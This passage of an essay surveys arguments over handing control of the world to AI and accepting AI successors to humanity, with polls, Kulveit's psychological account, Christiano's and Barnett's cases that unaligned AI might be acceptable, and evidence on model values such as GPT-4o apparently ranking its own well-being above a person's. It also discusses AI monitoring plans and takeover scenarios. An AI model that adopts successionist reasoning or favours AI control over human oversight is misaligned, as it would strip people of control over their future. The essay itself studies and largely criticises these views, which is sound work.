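Wanting an AI that will always protect us is also in tension with wanting one that keeps improving its values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be dangerous to fix present-day values forever, just as it would have been dangerous for the ancient Egyptians to fix theirs. But an AI free to revise its values might one day be convinced by Shiller's argument that humanity should make way for happier beings. On the total view, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler that was working properly could conclude that the solar system would do more good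 if other beings had it, and the people living there would have no way to object.

Someone who wants both a wise AI and a human future could hold one promise fixed, that people keep their home and their lives, and let everything else change. That seems the best answer to Torres, but it requires developers to make a mind far more intelligent than us keep a promise it might come to consider a moral mistake.

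A handover might also be temporary. The LessWrong forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AI systems might hand decisions back, so people should keep their own institutions in the meantime. Working parliaments and courts would give people institutions to return to, and would cost very little compared with the wealth that a handover is supposed to bring.

### Whether there is a workable alternative

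Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks its critics have no better proposal if superintelligence is coming. As far as he can tell, every alternative either involves something worse or would quickly collapse. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

Competition explains much of the instability. Suppose two companies use AI to run their research, and one has people check every decision. The other will move faster. The careful company can drop some of its checks or fall behind, and it will face the same choice next year. Redwood Research expects that as AI systems improve, it will become harder to compete without deferring to them. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon similarly argues, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but organizations that commit themselves to AI have prospered and end up giving it more and more of themselves.

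Barak has tried to describe how people could stay in control. They would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires the attempt but points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce. Barak thinks we would quickly lose control on the current path.

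Parekh hopes instead for billions of AIs working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. But people might still lose control. If the AIs did most of the work and competed with one another, the ones whose values spread best would gradually gain the most influence. Bentham's Bulldog warns that those values might be neither ours nor good.

These difficulties make a handover look better than other ways of living with superintelligence, but they aren't a reason to build superintelligence. The man Teslo met reached his conclusion only by assuming that nobody could stop it. Anyone who doubts that assumption can take the same difficulties as a reason to stop building it. Teslo also said, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

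Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has made a more modest request for reports on how much of the relevant work the companies have automated, which would give the US government a much better view of what is happening inside them. Without such reports, the public might not find out that people had lost control until long after it happened.

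## How common these views are and why people hold them

Dean Ball claims that handover is the "silent consensus" in AI safety circles. This is hard to check because nobody can easily count people who don't share their views. Most of the evidence comes from writers who have spent time among AI researchers and reported what they heard.

### Estimates from inside AI

According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. The 30–40% figure is best read as an impression, because her essay draws on what people told her in San Francisco, where she had moved only three weeks before publishing it. Even if she had asked 50 randomly chosen researchers and 35% had said yes, the true share could easily be anywhere from 22% to 48%. The people a newcomer meets are also not a random sample.

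Her estimate is about AI rule, not extinction. She calls handover "alarmingly common" but says that successionism doesn't seem popular or common, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. Williams describes handover as mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement seeks the most effective ways of doing good and strongly influences AI safety, and Anthropic in particular.

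The journalist Jasmine Sun got a different impression from long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs, which she described in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026 (Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*). Some influential people told her they didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge, or would prefer that humans didn't. One said his worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", and by monkeys he meant humans. Another was more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. But Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs.

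Sun and Teslo could both be right, because they seem to be counting different people. Sun describes researchers who have stopped caring whether humans are in control. The supporters of handover Teslo describes include people who care deeply about humans and think an aligned AI would look after them best. Ball's "silent consensus" is broader still, since he says people who hold the view don't always think it's good. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 5 would be glad to see AI replace humanity, 30 would choose a handover for people's own sake, and another 30 expect a handover and regret it. Then 5%, 35% or 65% of them "accept" AI taking over, depending on what "accept" means.

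Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of extinction or disempowerment for a view about whether it would be bad. People who work on AI often estimate the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control this century, and someone who puts it at 25% may have devoted their career to preventing it.

A better estimate would need a survey with a list of people to sample from and separate questions about terminal extinction, extinction with successors and permanent AI rule. The survey would also have to be anonymous, because if Mowshowitz is right that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover to AI is deeply unwanted, people who support one have good reason not to say so publicly.

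### Arguments about successors on a podcast

Public statements by people in the field are a more systematic source. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that has featured many leading AI researchers and executives. The episodes date from 2018 to April 2025 and include 408 speakers, not all of whom discussed AI risk. Two language models independently broke each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third compared their versions and settled on one. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had not stated. For example, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody could control a superintelligence, they added the premise that humanity's destruction would be bad.

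Truong and colleagues compiled 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Extinction was the most discussed topic, with 43 pessimistic conclusions, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. They then paired every optimist with every pessimist and looked for the earliest premise on which each pair disagreed. They conclude that the two sides differ mainly over whether advanced AI will do things its designers can't anticipate, and hardly at all over moral values.

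Six speakers raised the idea of AI as a successor species, seven times in total. In these arguments, AI matches human abilities, people no longer contribute anything unique, and AI takes over the dominant role on Earth. All seven mentions are classed as pessimistic. On the optimistic side, four speakers argued that machines could carry life and a human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died. One thought that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than a biological catastrophe that killed everything on Earth, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and something interesting would still be happening in the universe.

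A few guests said things that a successionist might say, but more of them treated succession as a threat. That fits Teslo's impression that successionism is uncommon, though neither the guests nor the people she met were a random sample. The method may also understate moral disagreement, because speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated and the models had to fill them in. If a guest predicted that AI would succeed us and privately welcomed it, the models could easily have supplied the usual assumption that this would be bad.

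### Polls on human control

Much better figures exist for the general public. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, selected to be representative of American adults, about futures that AI companies would regard as a success. This section uses her summaries of the questions.

| Subject | Response |
|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose |
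| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| No superintelligent AI agents existing at all | 45% want this |

With 2,000 respondents, chance would usually move these figures by only two or three points. The third and fourth rows describe very similar futures, so the eight-point gap between them is probably due more to how the questions were asked than to chance. People who didn't reject a future also may not want to live in it. When the same poll asked about a world without work, 65% rejected it, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.

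The last row shows that the public's position is harder to satisfy than it first looks. 59% reject living under superintelligent AI, but only 45% want no superintelligent agents to exist, so at least 14% reject living under superintelligent AI without saying it shouldn't exist. Some of them may be unsure, but others presumably hope for superintelligence with people still in charge, which Mowshowitz thinks nobody knows how to provide.

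Teslo calls the results a rejection of "AI gone right". She points out that, if people in the industry are correct about the dangers, everyone else is being asked to accept a 10% risk of extinction for a future that most of them don't want. The results are strong evidence against any claim that the public would consent to a handover today. They are weaker evidence of what people would think after living alongside capable AI for ten years, because most respondents had probably never thought about the world they were asked to judge.

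### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

The Blue Rose questions are about who is in control, while Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed people about extinction itself. In their surveys, roughly two-thirds of respondents thought extinction would be bad, and at least a fifth called it neither good nor bad. Those who chose the neutral answer might hold something like the equivalence view, or they might not have known what to say.

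Experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, based on Parfit's comparison, help to explain such answers. Different groups of participants read different versions. The table covers the British participants who ranked the outcomes as expected. It gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they thought the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was bigger than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying.

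| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile but kills nobody | 47% |
| As the first, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| As the first, but survivors' descendants would have a very long and much better future | 77% |

More people see something special in the loss of the last zebras than in the loss of the last humans, probably because we think of zebras as a species and of people as individuals. The deaths of 80% of humanity would then take up most of our attention. The infertility version, which resembles No Children, supports this explanation. With no deaths to think about, twice as many participants gave weight to the missing future.

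Inattention can't be the whole explanation, however, because half of those told to consider the long term still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. A clear majority found it uniquely bad only when told that the future would be much better, both in this sample and in the American one. Many people therefore seem to care about humanity's future to the extent that it will be good.

The experiments didn't test whether people would accept a splendid future without humans, because the better future always belonged to humanity. A successionist might still take some encouragement from the results, because if the quality of the future is what matters to people, perhaps they would accept one. The Blue Rose poll comes a little closer to testing this. Its questions were about futures that their makers consider splendid, and most respondents rejected them. People seem to care whose future it is too, although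 a poll about AI rule can't establish how they would feel about AI successors.

### Kulveit's explanation

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) offers a psychological explanation for why some of those who know AI best, unlike most people, don't recoil from replacement. Most people who work on making AI more powerful know the argument that it could escape our control and kill us, but they continue the work. Few people can comfortably think of themselves as the villain, so this creates cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding beliefs that clash. People tend to relieve it by changing one of the beliefs.

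Other feelings add to the strain. People find it sad to think that their skills and achievements may soon count for nothing, and dreadful to dwell on everybody dying. They want to be on the winning side. They have also grown up with good evidence that new technology makes life better, and the warnings about AI contradict it. The most comforting idea would therefore be that the people building AI are heroes, that they are on the winning side, and that the future will be good.

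Successionism meets all three requirements. If humanity's role is to produce a greater mind, then an engineer whose work might end humanity is helping it fulfil that role. Kulveit doesn't suggest that anyone designed the idea to bring relief. People recombine existing ideas, such as Moravec's picture of machines as our children or the moral prestige of movements against prejudice, and repeat the combinations that relieve them most. AI systems may now be helping to spread the idea too, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win its users' sympathy, though AI companies have commercial reasons to train their models not to make such claims.

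Other beliefs relieve the same tension, such as the belief that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Kulveit expects successionism to be one of the less common of these beliefs, and Sun's interviews fit this well. The researchers she met mostly justified their work by the benefits AI would bring, by the thought that somebody would build it anyway, or by the need to secure their own future. A smaller group were indifferent to human control.

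### What evidence would support it

If Kulveit's account is right, the tension should be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI, and should grow as its arrival gets nearer. Teslo's impression that support for handover is higher inside AI companies fits this prediction. But people who already like the idea of powerful AI in charge are more likely to apply for jobs there, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. Handover also differs from successionism, and the evidence that successionism is concentrated in these companies is much weaker.

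Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people for their views before they join an AI company and again two years later. This would show whether successionists already held the view when they joined or adopted it through their work. Researchers could also compare people who build AI with people who don't, dividing each group by whether they think AI is dangerous. Dissonance should affect only builders who think it is dangerous. If builders who think AI is safe favored replacing humans with AI just as strongly, something else would have to explain it.

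An experiment would be better still. Psychologists could give a random half of a group of AI developers some other way to feel at ease about their work, perhaps by asking them to describe what they had done to make it safer. They could then ask the whole group what they think of AI replacing humanity. On Kulveit's account, the reassured half should find successionism less appealing than the other half.

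So far the only evidence comes from individual cases, and it is mixed. Musk's first post about humanity as a bootloader was hopeful and his second was apparently resigned, and in between he founded his own AI company. Kulveit would predict this, but Musk may only have changed his forecast. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, is a counterexample. In an interview that Teslo describes, he said that AI would make nearly everyone permanently unemployable, and that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI." He seems able to live with the tension without a story in which he is the hero.

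Kulveit's explanation also leaves out many of the people who accept human extinction. Benatar, for example, isn't building anything he would need to excuse. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when superintelligence was a distant prospect. Kulveit can fairly answer that he is explaining why an idea spreads, not who first thought of it. But then early believers don't count as evidence against his account, so it is more important to test its prediction about later ones.

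### Why the origin of a belief doesn't refute it

Even if Kulveit is right about the motives of every successionist in Silicon Valley, their view could still be true. A nervous pilot has a strong motive to believe that flying is safe. We know from accident records that it is, and a study of the pilot's nerves could not have shown that. Similarly, the strength of Shiller's argument for making way for happier beings depends on whether machines can be conscious and whether we owe the future better lives, not on whether people find it comforting.

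Kulveit accepts this. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately. He complains, for instance, that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the succession we are likely to get would be good.

How people came to hold a belief affects how much we should trust them about it. If 30% of AI developers would come to accept the replacement of humans by AI whether or not it was right, then learning that 30% accept it gives us no evidence about whether it is right. So if the dissonance account is correct, we shouldn't give extra weight to the views of people who accept replacement and understand AI well, because their expertise is in how the systems work and their acceptance would come from a need to reduce dissonance.

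One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread. People who believe they are saving the world also get to be heroes. Both sides were already making such accusations on the Lex Fridman podcast. In the arguments that Truong and colleagues collected, six pessimists blamed complacency or denial for the lack of caution about AI, while a few optimists attributed the fear of AI to a century of robot films, something like religion, or clever men's anxiety about losing status.

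Natural selection even more obviously explains the wish for humanity to survive. It favoured ancestors who feared death and loved their children, and would have done so whether or not the universe was better for having people in it. By the standard just applied to AI developers, the belief of two-thirds of respondents that extinction would be bad is not much evidence that it would be.

But a wish can matter morally without being true. Killing someone who wants to go on living thwarts that wish wherever it came from, and the same is true of stopping a couple from having a child they want. The belief that the universe would be worse without humans, long after everyone now alive has died, however, needs its own reasons, as successionism does.

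## Whether an AI successor's values matter

One reason to want humanity to continue is that whatever replaced us might make worse use of the universe. Scott Alexander tells two stories about this in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the optimistic one, AI systems resemble people but are cleverer. They live alongside us for a while, some people merge with them, and eventually they settle the galaxy, with art, political squabbles, philosophical questions and monuments to the great robots of the past. Their art is still art, though it would baffle us as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it does science only when that helps it make more paperclips.

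Alexander expects something between the two by default. He doubts that people would merge with AI, since they have never merged with their cars or laptops. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but the humans no longer add anything. If he is right, AI successors will have to get any values they share with us in some way other than merging.

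People who disagree about such stories are often answering different questions:

- Is it good in itself for an AI to get what it wants?
- Would its wants lead it to make a good world?
- Does a future have to embody our values to be good?

The answers can come apart. We might owe an AI some consideration and still have every reason to keep it from taking charge.

### Being kind to an AI and giving it control

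In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished caring about how an AI fares from being happy with whatever it chooses to do, and he worried that compassionate people would confuse the two. Companies can train AI systems to seem sympathetic. Christiano imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. If it were better than people at seeming human, anyone who objected would look like a moral monster.

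Some utilitarians think that satisfying an AI's wishes would be good in itself. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, defends this idea in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He sees no great moral difference between an AI's desire for a paperclip and a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. Both desires may look arbitrary, but satisfying either could please whoever has it, and a whole civilization of conscious beings could love making paperclips. For preference utilitarians, who think the good consists in beings getting what they want, whether the AI is conscious might not matter.

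On that last view, the pessimistic story isn't obviously worthless, because the paperclip maximizer gets exactly what it wants. But 8 billion people don't, and weighing their wishes against the maximizer's depends on how many beings it counts as. People greatly outnumber it if it is one being, but it outnumbers them if every computer it runs on counts separately. Alexander would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. It is unclear whether today's systems would qualify, since millions of copies of one model working together could be more like a hive mind than a nation.

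An AI's own welfare may matter much less than what it goes on to do. In Successors, a trillion happy AI systems have 80 trillion units of welfare in total. Suppose they settled 1,000 other star systems and created a trillion new beings in each. Those beings would add 80,000 trillion units if their lives were as good as their creators', or subtract the same amount if their lives were as bad as their creators' were good.

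Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an extreme case in which an AI with no feelings takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates vast numbers of beings with excellent lives. She says this needn't be an existential catastrophe. More generally, she thinks humans are special from an impartial point of view because of our intelligence and unusually large capacity for well-being. If another species or an AI with both replaced us, our extinction need not be a catastrophe from that point of view.

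Greaves discusses a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people would have very poor lives, and says that people who study existential risk worry about it as much as about extinction. People living under such a regime would be as intelligent and sentient as we are, so those traits don't guarantee good lives. An impartial observer who cares about welfare therefore has to ask what AI successors would do with their power.

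### What we would want from another civilization

Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a future controlled by a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as one with an aligned AI.

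He thought some unaligned AIs would meet this standard, and his argument began with the golden rule. Many people would think it wrong for Earth to ruin the inhabitants of Alpha Centauri for its own benefit, even if they could never do anything for us. If aligning AI turns out to be very difficult, our relationship to an unaligned AI might resemble our relationship to those aliens, since we would have all the power only because we got here first. Insisting on our own values could lead to extinction, or to an AI that creates a world nobody would want, so a good citizen of the cosmos might prefer to hand control to an unaligned AI.

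Christiano then described an odder version. A civilization could simulate evolution until intelligent creatures appeared, wait until they were almost as advanced as itself, and then show them the real world and give them control of it. Suppose 100 civilizations each face a 10% risk of extinction if they try to build an aligned AI, so that about ten would die out. If all 100 instead hand over control to simulated civilizations resembling one another, each loses its own planet but creatures like its members gain another, and none of the 100 need die out.

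Selfish civilizations would spoil this arrangement by keeping their own planets while creatures like them took over others. To prevent this, Christiano proposed testing the simulated creatures first and releasing only those that would make the same offer. He added that we might be the ones being tested in somebody else's simulation, which gives us a selfish reason to be generous too.

Christiano admitted that this was a crazy way to build AI. The testers would have to predict what an alien society would do at a stage they could not fully simulate, and creatures who suspected a test could pretend to be generous. But the example supports the modest conclusion that if a successor's values came from much the same process as ours, it is hard to see why ours should be better just because we came first.

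The conclusion may not extend to the AI systems that companies build. Evolved creatures that lived in groups would probably have some notion of fairness, but an automated version of a company like PepsiCo might not. Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish would recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by failing to align it, though he could imagine changing his estimate to 0% or more than 90% after further thought. An AI that recovered only 25% would fall far short of his standard for a good successor. He saw the idea as a backup plan and strongly preferred aligned AI, which would give people more time to think.

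### Barnett's case against preferring human control

Barnett goes further and argues that impartial utilitarians have no strong reason to prefer human control. To justify that preference, they would need to show that aligned AI systems are more likely than unaligned ones either to be conscious or to fill the universe with happy beings. He thinks consciousness arises too easily for alignment to affect it much. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

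Barnett's argument about filling the universe with happy beings depends on what people are like. Few people are total utilitarians, and a growing number don't want children. People bring other conscious creatures into existence mostly to use them, for instance as meat. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals in them. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves. AI systems that learned from human writing would pick up our moral concepts, and he thinks they might act on utilitarian ones more often than we do.

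*The standard case for delaying AI* (2025) applies this to the risk of extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization behind, but an AI that killed everyone would probably build one of its own. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people now alive, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the 10²³ or more future lives that Bostrom thinks space could support.

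Barnett therefore weighs the danger to existing people against the benefits AI could bring them. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during those ten years. Lowering the risk to 8 billion people by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths.

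This arithmetic works only if a human future and an AI future have almost exactly the same expected value. If the AI future were 1% worse, then with 10²³ lives at stake, the difference would be equivalent to 10²¹ lives. Lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁹ lives, about ten billion times as many as would be lost during the delay. If the AI future were 1% better, the case for hurrying would be just as strong. Barnett says we have too little evidence to tell which would be better, but that is no reason to think they are equally good.

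He gives a stronger reply in his 2026 essay, arguing that nobody can reliably predict effects over billions of years, and that delay might only postpone the same AI takeover without changing what came after it. This may well justify concentrating on people alive today. But someone could share this general doubt about long-term planning and still be fairly sure that the paperclip maximizer would make a worse galaxy than we would.

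### How fragile value is

Barnett expects AI systems that learn from us to have values roughly like ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that rough similarity isn't enough. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom. It might work out the best possible experience and then repeat it until the stars burned out, and that future would contain almost nothing we would recognize as worthwhile.

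Alexander's optimistic story could lose its appeal in the same way. He points out that any goal gives an AI some reason to study physics, but that art may come largely from our wish to impress one another, and music from accidents in the design of our brains. AI systems that weren't individuals in our sense might have neither art nor music. Training an AI intensively towards one goal could also remove any curiosity it started with.

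The boredom example works only for people who value variety, since someone who thinks only pleasure matters would see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever. The example also assumes that a single mind controls everything and pursues its goals to the limit. This is true in the pessimistic story but not in the optimistic one, where the AI systems have political factions. If a thousand kinds of AI shared the galaxy, and each lacked a different human value, the gaps in any one of them might matter much less.

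In his 2024 essays *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values lead to hugely different worlds when pursued to the limit, this should apply to the differences between people too. A neighbour who reflected for a million years with superintelligent help might want a future that you would find almost worthless. So either value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, or keeping humans in charge doesn't protect it.

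Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we should trust AI, because treating an alien mind gently doesn't guarantee that it will be gentle in return. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who loved the bears he lived among in Alaska and was killed and eaten by one. But Carlsmith is also wary of the wish to control the whole future, which is one of the things we fear in the paperclip maximizer. Decency includes leaving other people room to live by values we don't share, as neighbours often do. A successor that respected such boundaries could differ from us in many other ways without eliminating everything we care about.

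### How small a target the best futures are

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought make a related argument that doesn't depend on strange minds. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between extinction and a best feasible future. Any future above 0.5 counts as mostly great.

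MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war is over, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most of us would be delighted with this future. Yet it might still miss most of the value within reach:

- On the total view, size matters enormously. Even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because there are about 20 billion galaxies that we could affect.
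- If people own digital minds as property, the arrangement might be a grave wrong even if the minds enjoy their work.
- If only experience matters, rich lives full of striving would waste resources that could support far more bliss. If friendship and achievement matter too, a universe of bliss would be the mistake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger with a model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others would be worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures would be worth at least half that.

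These figures depend heavily on the number of factors. With 60 of them, the average value would be less than a billionth of a billionth. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since no factor can be negative. This omission matters for AI successors. The paperclip maximizer in Alexander's story creates nobody who suffers, but a real one might find it efficient to build workers that felt pain and would have no reason to care about their suffering.

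If the best futures are such a small target, almost every human future will miss it too. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be, but he now puts it at 5–10%, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). If people with aligned AI would achieve 8% of the best feasible value on average, an AI would need to achieve only 7.2% to be a good successor in Christiano's sense.

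Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that people are very unlikely to reach a near-best future unless they try hard to work out what is best, even when the answer is counterintuitive, and then to bring it about. An AI with a fixed goal such as making paperclips would not try to do this, but one that cared about getting ethics right might try harder than humans would. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer humans to AI successors that don't care about ethics, but not to those that do.

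A low score on this scale can also sound worse than it is. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Such a world would hardly be barren or hollow. An AI civilization worth a thousandth of the best possible future might likewise be very good, and far better than an empty galaxy.

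### Whether a superintelligence would discover what is right

None of this would matter much if every sufficiently intelligent mind came to have good values. Häggström explains what that would require:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, a position known as moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
3. Any such mind that discovers them will act on them.

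He calls the combination a "Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Suppose someone gave the first claim a 60% chance of being true, the second a 60% chance if the first is true, and the third a 60% chance if the first two are. Those estimates imply only about a 22% chance that all three are true.

The claim about acting on moral truths is especially doubtful. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead would have to judge the change by its existing standard, the number of paperclips that would result. By that standard, it should usually keep its goal. It might do so even if it knew everything about ethics, just as a con artist can know exactly what honesty requires and still deceive people.

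Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip maximizer would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy it and its paperclips, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips forever if it rewrites its goal. The maximizer accepts because this gets it more paperclips, so the change involves no moral insight. Häggström acknowledges that his argument is somewhat circular, since someone who thinks moral knowledge changes what we want would deny that a superintelligence could have a goal so resistant to change.

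The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to him a possible middle position, in which reflection might lead minds towards a few final goals instead of just one. In that case, the values an AI started with would determine which of these goals it reached, and its makers would still need to choose those values carefully.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even people with superintelligent advisers would all reach the same moral views. They compare moral reflection to people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Today nearly everyone agrees that health and wealth are good, largely because they are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will start to disagree about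 what a good life looks like.

This weakens Barnett's hope that AI systems will resemble us because they learn from our writing. They could agree with us about nearly everything now and still end up with very different values.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president said he had received a revelation that it should do so. Developers can retrain an AI that expresses values they dislike, so it would be rash to treat its agreement with them as an independent discovery of moral truth.

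Even if all three of Häggström's claims were true, we might not like the moral truth the AI found. If only pleasure matters, a superintelligence that faithfully followed morality would replace us with hedonium. Someone could accept this conclusion and still be sad about it as a human being, or could take it as good evidence that pleasure isn't all that matters. But the moral truth could include a right not to be killed, in which case a superintelligence that discovered it would leave us alone.

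### Whose attitudes would settle the matter

Perhaps there are no moral truths of this kind, and things have value only because somebody values them. The paperclip galaxy would then be terrible by our standards and perfect by the maximizer's, and there would be no neutral standard for choosing between them. One reader of *The standard case for delaying AI* made a similar argument: AI systems probably won't care about the same things as humans, so a universe under their control would be worse by our standards.

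Barnett replies by asking whose values are being used as the standard. His own values differ from most people's, and the values of people today may differ from those of later generations. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments and seeing whether they still sound fair.

There is no special reason to want North Americans' values to survive, but that is partly because other people's values are about as good. If North Americans were the only people on Earth who minded cruelty, everyone with an interest in avoiding cruelty would have a reason to want North Americans' values to survive. Similarly, the objection to a paperclip maximizer, an AI that values only making paperclips, is about its values, and someone could make that objection without caring about its species.

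Each possible answer to Barnett's question has a difficulty. If my own attitudes determine what I should call good, I can consistently prefer a human future, but I can't expect this to persuade anyone who prefers a different one. If the attitudes of everyone now alive determine it, the changes in human values that Hanson expects even without AI could be as great a loss as replacement by AI. We could appeal instead to what people would value after long reflection, but nobody knows what that is, and people may not all end up valuing the same things.

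Counting the successors' own attitudes makes the test too easy, because whoever builds the successors can make them approve of any world. For example, a galaxy of AIs content to make paperclips would pass as easily as the robots with their monuments.

The demand that a future embody "our values" can also mean either that we approve of it by our own values or that its inhabitants share them. A mother can be glad that her daughter loves a kind of music she can't stand herself. Many readers approve of Alexander's optimistic story in much the same way. The robots' art isn't ours, but we like the idea of other beings having art, curiosity and friends of their own. Their values don't have to match ours, though we still judge by our own standards whether they are good enough. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept this, but they would disagree about how many possible minds would have good enough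 values.

Here is how several answers apply to the two stories, assuming that in the optimistic one the humans die out peacefully.

| What makes a future good | Optimistic story | Pessimistic story |
|---|---|---|
| Good experiences | Good if the AI systems are conscious and mostly happy | Worthless once the humans are dead |
| Beings getting what they want, conscious or not | Good | Good for the maximizer, bad for its victims |
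| Moral truths that every superintelligence would act on | Good, unless the truth requires something else | Impossible, unless the truth favours paperclips |
| Moral truths that a superintelligence might ignore | Depends on the truths | Almost certainly bad |
| The attitudes of people alive today | Good to those who welcome such heirs | Bad to almost everyone |
| The successors' attitudes | Good | Good, if the maximizer has attitudes |

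How the successors take over also reveals something about their values. Alexander imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property come before the question of whether fighting back would be prejudiced. He also thinks aliens who would kill us for our planet aren't as superior as they believe. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force.

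That requirement seems sensible even for someone who cares only about the long run, because beings that would kill 8 billion people for their resources might treat any weaker minds they met or made the same way.

### What today's models show about their values

The argument between Barnett and his critics would be easier to settle if we knew what AI systems would want without human supervision. Barnett finds the evidence encouraging because, he says, models have become better at doing what users want, they seem ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations, and nothing suggests this is an elaborate act. But as with a handover, good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what an AI would do without it.

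To study the preferences behind this good behaviour, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Larger models chose more consistently, as if from a single ranking of outcomes. Some rankings were ones no developer would have wanted. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, and its own well-being more than a middle-class American's.

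The growing consistency matters because an AI needs fairly stable preferences to pursue them across a galaxy, or for satisfying them to count as something that could be good for it. The particular rankings are weaker evidence. A model forced to choose between two lives will produce a ranking even if it would have rated them equal given the option, and its hypothetical choices may not predict what it would do with real power.

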